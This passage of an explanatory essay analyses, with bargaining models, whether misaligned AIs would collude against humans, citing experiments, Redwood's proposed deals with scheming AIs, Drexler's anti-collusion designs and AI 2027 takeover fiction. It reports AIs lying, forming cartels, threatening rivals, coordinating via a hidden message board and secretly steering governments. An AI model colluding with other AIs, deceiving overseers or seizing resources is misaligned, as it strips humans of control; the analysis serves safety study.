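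The two experiments also differed in that the sellers knew about each other from the start and could divide the market, while the programmers began unaware of each other and competed over a single codebase. Anthropic's results therefore can't show how much of the difference in outcomes came from equal positions. The results are consistent with experiments on people, who coordinate much more easily when nobody has to accept less than a rival.

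Thinking alike helps agents only when they should all do the same thing. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran, agents that could communicate settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards. In another experiment, agents competing for limited computing capacity flooded the system with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

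Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, also studied competition for limited capacity. In each round, three or four agents decided without communicating whether to request a unit of a resource. Smaller models overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds and larger ones in 72.5%, though other differences between the runs may account for part of the gap. With one unit available, three agents that each requested it with probability one-third would overload the system in only 26% of rounds.

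That comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. An agent gained a point if it requested when there was room or held back when the others caused an overload, and lost a point otherwise. If the other two each request a third of the time, requesting earns the point with probability 4/9 and holding back with probability only 1/9, so each agent would score higher on average by requesting more often. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent requests half the time and the system overloads in half of all rounds. Much of the overload may therefore reflect the agents' incentives rather than an inability to coordinate.

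### Assigned goals and lasting goals

The agents in these experiments got their goals from a prompt or a scoring rule. Losing the codebase had no further consequences for the copy assigned to Go, but an agent with a lasting goal might lose something it would still care about many years later. High stakes also make it harder to find an acceptable contest. If the codebase in the example mattered ten times as much relative to the harm from fighting, each copy would need at least a 32% chance of winning. The Rust copy could then propose a test that it would win at most 35% of the time, instead of 53%.

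A lasting goal could also make agents more willing to compromise. If they expected to deal with each other again, they would have more to lose from a reputation for sabotage or broken promises. The theory allows for both effects, and a four-hour experiment with no later dealings can't show which would be stronger.

Training may matter as much as the stakes do. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that training agents to work for a coordinating agent could make them too ready to defer to a group, while competitive training could make them more exploitative. Anthropic at one point trained Claude to resist hostile agents, and Claude then lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business. According to Anderson, this behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left such training out of Opus 4.8. Mythos 5's willingness to make peace might be just as sensitive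 to training, so it is weak evidence about agents whose training gave them goals of their own.

Most of these experiments also paired copies of one model, which are likely to share habits and ideas of fairness that systems from different developers might not share. Anderson discusses a real case in which OpenAI agents coordinated through a hidden message board during an attack on the company Hugging Face. But those agents all wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test, which every agent could use without leaving fewer for the rest, so they had no shares to dispute.

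There is even less evidence about alliances. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), nobody had yet published a comparison of language models and people in the kind of contest Ke and colleagues used to study allies. The experiments described here don't test whether agents with different goals would work together against a common opponent when they expect a dispute over the gains.

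## Whether misaligned AIs would fall out over gains taken from humans

Without experiments on such alliances, the debate about misaligned AIs relies on reasoning and historical comparison. One hopeful argument is that such AIs would get in each other's way. They could take far more from humans together than separately, but they might never agree on how to share it. The argument has four premises:

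- The AIs have different goals.
- They would have to divide whatever they took.
- No division is obvious to all of them.
- Without an agreement on shares, they would not act together.

### Different goals and shared ones

The argument fails if the AIs want the same thing. Suppose two copies of a model both want the world to contain as much of something as possible. Neither cares which copy controls the resources, so they have no reason to dispute how to divide them. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about a race to build superhuman AI, hundreds of thousands of copies of a system named Agent-4 work as one collective, and individual copies don't mind if their developers shut them down.

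Copies don't always share a goal in this sense. A copy that wants resources for itself has as much to dispute with another copy as with an unrelated AI. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* similarly argues that an AI that cares about its own future can't count on its successor to care about that future too. (A schemer is an AI that secretly works against its developers.) If training leaves an AI's goals largely to chance, two misaligned models will probably end up with different ones, and developers could make this more likely by changing the training data between models. But companies train their systems on similar data with similar methods, so even competitors' models may not have sharply different goals.

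AIs can also have different goals without having opposed ones. Suppose that getting everything is worth 1 to A, and that A gets 0 if B takes everything or if humans shut both AIs down. A would then much rather help B defeat the humans and toss a coin for the winnings, which is worth 0.5, than let the humans win. The coin toss would be no better than a shutdown only if B's victory were worth −1 to A. Two AIs with unrelated goals compete for resources, but they have no reason to object so strongly to each other's success.

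Some pairs of AIs would have goals that hardly conflict. An AI that wanted to use the Earth and one that wanted distant galaxies could each take what it valued most. But energy and computing power are useful for almost any ambitious goal, so most pairs of AIs would have something to divide.

### Which shares each would accept

Suppose A and B are considering an attempt to take everything humans have, a prize worth 1. A joint attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 and a solo attempt with probability 0.1. Failure leaves an AI with nothing. If A's agreed share is s, joining is worth 0.6s to A and going alone is worth 0.1, so A accepts any share above 1/6. So does B, so both prefer a joint attempt to acting alone whenever A's share is between 1/6 and 5/6.

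This wide range makes a deal attractive, because A and B together expect 0.6 from a joint attempt and only 0.2 from separate ones. It also gives them a lot to argue about, since A's share could vary by two thirds of the prize without giving either side a reason to reject the deal.

Half each is an obvious answer when the two are equally strong. Now suppose that A would succeed alone with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.05. A needs at least 1/3 of the prize and B at least 1/12, and several principles give answers within that range:

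| Principle | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% |
| Equal gains over going alone | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Shares in proportion to solo chances | 80% | 20% |

A could point out that it is four times as likely as B to succeed alone. B could reply that A can't reach 0.6 without B. They might also disagree about the probabilities, since neither has made such an attempt before.

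A dispute of this kind can waste much of the gains without ending the alliance. In the original example, suppose each AI holds out for three quarters of the prize. In the war of attrition described earlier, each then expects only what it would get by conceding at once, 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, so together they lose half of what they could have had. But 0.15 is still more than the 0.1 each would expect from acting alone, so neither prefers to do so. With a discount rate of 0.1, the standoff lasts 10 periods on average, and humans could use that time to notice the danger or strengthen their defences.

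### When there is no agreement

AIs could also act first and argue later about how to divide the gains. Like the wartime allies in the earlier example, two equally strong parties can gain from an alliance even if they expect to fight each other after it wins. The premise that disagreement prevents joint action is therefore the weakest of the four. It is most plausible when each AI has to give up something valuable before the attempt, or when one would be helpless against the other afterwards.

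Humans could still be in danger even if A and B never act together. If each makes its own attempt, with an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. That is much lower than the 60% chance if they act together, but still substantial. A war between powerful AIs could also kill many bystanders.

With more than two AIs, a dispute can exclude some of them without stopping the others. Suppose three AIs seek a prize worth 1, and succeed with probability 0.6 if all take part and 0.5 if any two do. However the three divide the prize, some pair expects at most 0.4 between them and would do better without the third. But if A and B form a pair and expect 0.25 each, C can offer A 0.3 and keep 0.2. No arrangement is stable unless the members can bind themselves to it. The AIs therefore always have grounds to dispute the division, but this stops protecting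 humans as soon as any two of them agree. A larger number of AIs protects humans much better if the plan needs all of them.

### What colonial history suggests

Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023) that hostility between AGIs would not save humans. In one of his stories, two rival industrial nations arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. A member of the tribe offers to help one nation against the other in exchange for protection. But the nations know each other's history and meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe. The nation that receives the offer hints at it to gain an advantage in talks with its rival. The rival works out the scheme and makes a better offer than the tribe's, and the two nations then reach a deal that harms the tribe.

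Ruthenis thinks this happens because parties that communicate easily have more chances to adjust a deal in their own favour. AIs might have a further advantage if they could verify one another's goals. Humans couldn't join such an agreement, because people who knew how to verify an AI's goals could have built a trustworthy AI.

Quick communication better explains why humans might be left out than how the AIs would divide the gains. It helps A and B find possible deals and learn what the other wants. But it doesn't make either prefer the smaller share, and faster messages didn't shorten the standoff in the war of attrition.

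One critic of the essay objected that colonial powers often fought each other and that local peoples took sides in those wars. The Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, and the critic thought their choice of allies was probably important. Ruthenis asked in reply how often colonised peoples came out ahead by playing both sides. The critic has a good case that the stronger parties didn't simply unite. But European powers divided much of Africa between them while remaining rivals, so conflict between stronger parties did not reliably protect the peoples they colonised.

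Humans start with advantages over AIs that colonised peoples did not have over their colonisers, because humans build and train the AIs and own the machines they run on. However, colonised peoples could in principle learn the colonisers' technology and catch up, and humans may be unable to do the same with AIs.

The critic also doubted that every powerful AI would be completely indifferent to people. Several AIs might each care about humans somewhat, in different and imperfect ways. They could then all support human survival, and they might ally with humans against the other AIs. The critic compared this to the Second World War, in which the Allies had more in common with each other than Germany and Japan did. The Soviet Union fits the comparison badly because it cooperated with Germany before fighting it. Humans would also become less useful as allies if the AIs kept growing stronger, so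 this alliance would probably need AIs that valued people for their own sake.

### Bargaining or enforcement

In a 2019 online discussion, participants disagreed about what mainly stops people from cooperating. One thought it was bargaining, citing children fighting over a toy, a couple arguing about the dishes, and war. If so, AIs would face the same obstacle, however intelligent they were. Another thought enforcement was usually the larger problem. Everyone in a large company might gain if nobody shirked or schemed for promotion, but no one can enforce an agreement to stop. Similarly, universities can easily reward academics for publishing papers, but not for working on the most important problems.

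The first participant then suggested that war happens only when the two sides disagree about who would win, and that AIs might be better at settling such questions. The other replied with an example. Suppose everyone knows that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, at a cost of $1 trillion to each. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if A loses the roll, it can attack anyway. B's overall chance of being conquered is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B is worse off for agreeing to the die. Powell raised this problem about lotteries. B could instead surrender in return for compensation, but A could take the compensation back once it was in control.

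Whether enforcement or bargaining is the main obstacle matters for the argument about AIs because technology could help much more with enforcement. AIs that could make binding agreements would have solved most of the enforcement problem, but they could still fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Better enforcement also makes more divisions sustainable, which gives the parties more to disagree about. But it makes every agreement more valuable too, which is a reason to settle. In the example above, the possible gain from a joint attempt is so large that A and B would need to be very stubborn or very distrustful to give it up altogether.

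Participants in the discussion suggested that AIs might find bargaining easier too, for example if they could inspect their own goals and feed them into a formal rule for dividing gains. They would still have to choose a rule and find some way to check what each had entered. AIs that were better at detecting lies might also be better at lying.

### Whether the AIs would form one side

Matthew Barnett, of the AI training company Mechanize, questions whether AIs would unite against humans. He expects some AIs to coordinate better than people do, but sees no natural coalition that contains all of them and no humans. If AIs were far more productive than people, they could become rich by trading, without the losses of a war. They would also want laws that protected them from one another. Barnett compares this to how societies treat people over 80. Younger people could take their wealth, but a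 system that allowed this might later let others take wealth from those younger people when they grew old. An AI that expected newer models to overtake it would have a similar reason to respect human property.

This argument depends on whether taking from humans would make every AI fear that it would be next. If it did, the AIs would have good reason to refuse. But humans and AIs are obviously different, and a rule that protected only AIs might become a focal point. Barnett's critics also note that if human labour became nearly worthless and humans couldn't defend their property, AIs might gain more from taking it than from trading. Peaceful trade could also leave AIs in control of almost everything, which some of these critics consider nearly as bad as a violent takeover.

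Barnett adds that humans and AIs should usually prefer a settlement to a fight, because both sides lose something by fighting. But under the bargaining theory above, the terms depend on how much the AIs would lose in a fight. If they would lose very little, a settlement could leave humans with very little, and the AIs might later become strong enough to ignore it.

Yudkowsky is much less hopeful. He argues that if twenty superintelligences could all do better by cooperating, people shouldn't expect to design incentives that stop them. He also thinks humans couldn't reason reliably about the AIs' code and so couldn't join their agreements. His argument is a strong reason to expect superintelligent systems to look for a deal. It doesn't explain which deal they would choose, although they would gain a lot from solving that problem.

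Eric Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, argues that whether AIs collude depends on how people organise them. In the arrangement Drexler proposes, AI systems compete to suggest plans and to find faults in each other's suggestions. Humans choose a plan, specialised systems carry out its parts, and others monitor the work. Drexler contrasts conditions that help collusion with conditions that hinder it:

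| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| few participants | many participants |
| a plan that works even if some refuse | a plan that fails if anyone refuses |
| similar histories and goals | different histories and opposed roles |
| free communication | restricted communication |
| repeated decisions that others can see | single decisions that others can't easily see |
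| shared knowledge of the situation | little shared knowledge of it |

In the theory of repeated games, several of these conditions make cooperation harder. A system that makes one decision and keeps no memory of it has no later rounds in which to punish a partner or receive a reward. Restricted communication makes it harder to find a common plan. The arrangement is meant to keep the AIs from reaching or enforcing an agreement, so Drexler's case doesn't require them to quarrel over shares, and the arrangement could work even if an equal split were obvious.

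Drexler needs to show only that some arrangements prevent collusion, while anyone who claims that superintelligent systems will always collude has to show that none do. But a safe design protects people only if developers use it. Many AI systems already work over the internet, where it is hard to restrict communication, and a less careful company could build a more unified system. Adding more AIs doesn't always help either. Dictators often keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a larger group can more easily find enough supporters for a coup. As in the example with three AIs, a large group is safer only if the plotters need nearly everyone to join.

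### A competing offer from humans

Instead of waiting for the AIs to fall out, humans can credibly promise each one a certain share h of all resources if it refuses to join an attempt. If A values resources linearly, so that twice as much is worth twice as much, it joins only if 0.6s is greater than h. A and B must then each get more than h/0.6 of the prize, which is possible only if h is below 0.3. If humans offer each AI slightly more than 0.3, no division satisfies both A and B, and humans keep almost 40% of the resources.

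Humans can offer less if additional resources matter less and less to the AIs. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so that a quarter of the prize is worth half as much as all of it. A now joins only if 0.6√s exceeds √h, or s exceeds h/0.36. The limit falls to 0.18 each, and humans can keep almost 64%. These AIs also need less from each other, since each would accept as little as 1/36 of the prize instead of going alone. But the human offer is certain and a joint attempt is a gamble, and certainty is worth more to an AI that gains little from a very large share.

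The dispute over shares can reduce how much humans need to offer. If A and B have settled on half each and value resources linearly, humans have to offer each of them more than 0.3. If both insist on three quarters and neither will compromise, holding out is worth only 0.15 to each, so humans could win them over with slightly more than 30% of the resources in total instead of 60%. But a good human offer would also give A and B a reason to compromise with each other, so humans couldn't count on the smaller offer being enough.

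Humans could also try to win over just one of them. B would let A have up to 5/6 of the prize before it preferred to act alone, a share worth 0.5 to A. An offer of slightly more than 0.5 to A would therefore break the alliance whatever B proposed. Humans would give up less this way than by making offers to both, but B could still make its own attempt, with a 10% chance of success. The same offer would fail with two copies that shared a goal and valued resources linearly. Each copy would count the other's gains as its own, so humans would have to offer one of them more than 0.6.

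All these figures assume the AIs believe that humans will pay what they offer. The next table shows the smallest offer per AI that leaves no acceptable split if the AIs think humans might not pay.

| Chance that humans pay | Linear value | Square-root value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Below 60%, humans couldn't offer enough even if they gave away everything. The AIs' distrust of each other, by contrast, can lower the offer humans need to make. If A and B were equally strong and expected the winner of a later fight to take the whole prize, the joint attempt would be worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to each, before subtracting losses from the fight. With linear value, humans would still have to offer about 0.3. With square-root value, an offer of 0.09 would be enough, because an even chance of the whole prize is worth much less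 than half the prize for certain.

### Deals with weaker AIs

The share of resources humans would have to give up also depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed. If A and B had a 90% chance, humans would have to give up at least 90% in total if each AI's value rises linearly with its resources, or 81% if it rises with their square root. At a 5% chance, the figures would be 5% and 0.25%. Humans are therefore in the best position to bargain before AIs become powerful.

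Redwood Research proposes making deals with misaligned AIs while they have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI expects its developers to replace it with a more capable model soon. It could hope that a later AI would take over and reward it, but the two can't negotiate beforehand because the later AI doesn't exist yet. Humans can make it an offer directly. Redwood describes this as a coalitional game in which the early AI can side with humans or with its successors.

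In the main proposal, a company would pay a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and help make later systems safer. The foundation would hold most of the money until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Even an AI that values resources linearly might accept, because its own prospects are poor and its help could greatly reduce the danger from later systems.

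Redwood applies Fearon's three explanations for war to these negotiations. Private information is a problem because an AI that admits to being misaligned may weaken its position, and may not remember the conversation. Redwood expects indivisible issues to be rare. The main obstacle is commitment, since an AI can't sue a company that breaks its promise. Companies could build trust by keeping small promises now, giving the foundation legal duties and paying some rewards immediately. A larger offer can make up for some distrust, as in the table, but Redwood warns that an implausibly large one might look like a trick.

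Supporters of deals between humans and misaligned AIs argue that humans may be more credible partners for an AI than other AIs are. Humans can use courts and contracts that they want to preserve, whereas an AI planning a takeover is already breaking promises, which gives its allies reason to distrust it. An AI that accepts a deal could also warn humans about the others.

Sceptics doubt that humans would offer a large part of all future resources, even if doing so were sensible. A small payment might need only a few people's approval, but a promise of legal rights or a share of space would need government support. People might also be unable to tell which of several very capable AIs was being truthful. These objections are strongest for powerful AIs that want as many resources as possible and weaker for the early AIs in Redwood's proposal, although nobody knows whether such early AIs will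 want things that humans can provide without giving up much.

### Two fictional settlements

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, have somewhat different misaligned goals and agree to support each other against humans. They later persuade both governments to replace them with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1. The public believes it will serve both countries, but it serves the two AIs' goals and eventually wipes out humanity. The replacement is gradual, to discourage cheating. If one side broke the agreement when 30% of its systems were running Consensus-1, it would have to fight that part of its own infrastructure as well as its rival. The story describes this process in some detail but doesn't give each AI's share of the gains.

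*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is a story about two misaligned AIs, the American Agent-4 and the Chinese Deep-2, and a third AI, Elara-3, that is loyal to the United States. Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have a 10% chance of taking over, and they expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon. They threaten a devastating conflict and propose a settlement. Under its terms, Elara-3 can do as it likes with the Earth, and the three AIs divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 manages 25% for the United States and its allies.

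In the story, Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese leadership, which is much more powerful than the governments that rely on Agent-4. Together the two get more than their strength would justify because Elara-3 wants to avoid deaths and, like the people it represents, prefers a smaller, safer share to a gamble. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are more willing to risk everything.

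Other divisions would have been just as easy to defend. Neither Agent-4 nor Deep-2 could seize power alone, so Agent-4 could have demanded half of their combined 75%. Elara-3's side would probably win a war, yet it accepts only a quarter. If it had a 90% chance of victory and valued space linearly, accepting a quarter would make sense only if the war destroyed at least 72% of the value of winning. If value instead rose with the square root of the space held, the figure would be 44%. Losses on that scale are possible in a war with biological weapons, but the story doesn't show that the AIs had to arrive at this division or would do so quickly.

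The three AIs also need a way to enforce their deal. They design their own Consensus-1 to uphold a public arms-control treaty and, secretly, the division of space. Until there are enough special chips to run it, countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and inspect the rest. The AI Futures Project uses the story to illustrate that cooperation is often possible but requires credible commitments. The author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and then one in which it enforced a treaty that upheld the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. The author then returned to a system that serves the AIs' own deal, but wasn't sure whether this reflected something real or a lack of imagination.

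The story illustrates a settlement but isn't evidence that AIs would reach one. The author thinks the deal could plausibly collapse, in which case Agent-4 and Deep-2 would attempt a takeover and a world war would follow. The author found it hard to say which outcome was more likely, and had the deal hold largely because that was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped shape the scenario, found its sequence of upheaval and treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, though he had often seen similar events in the group's simulation exercises. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything.
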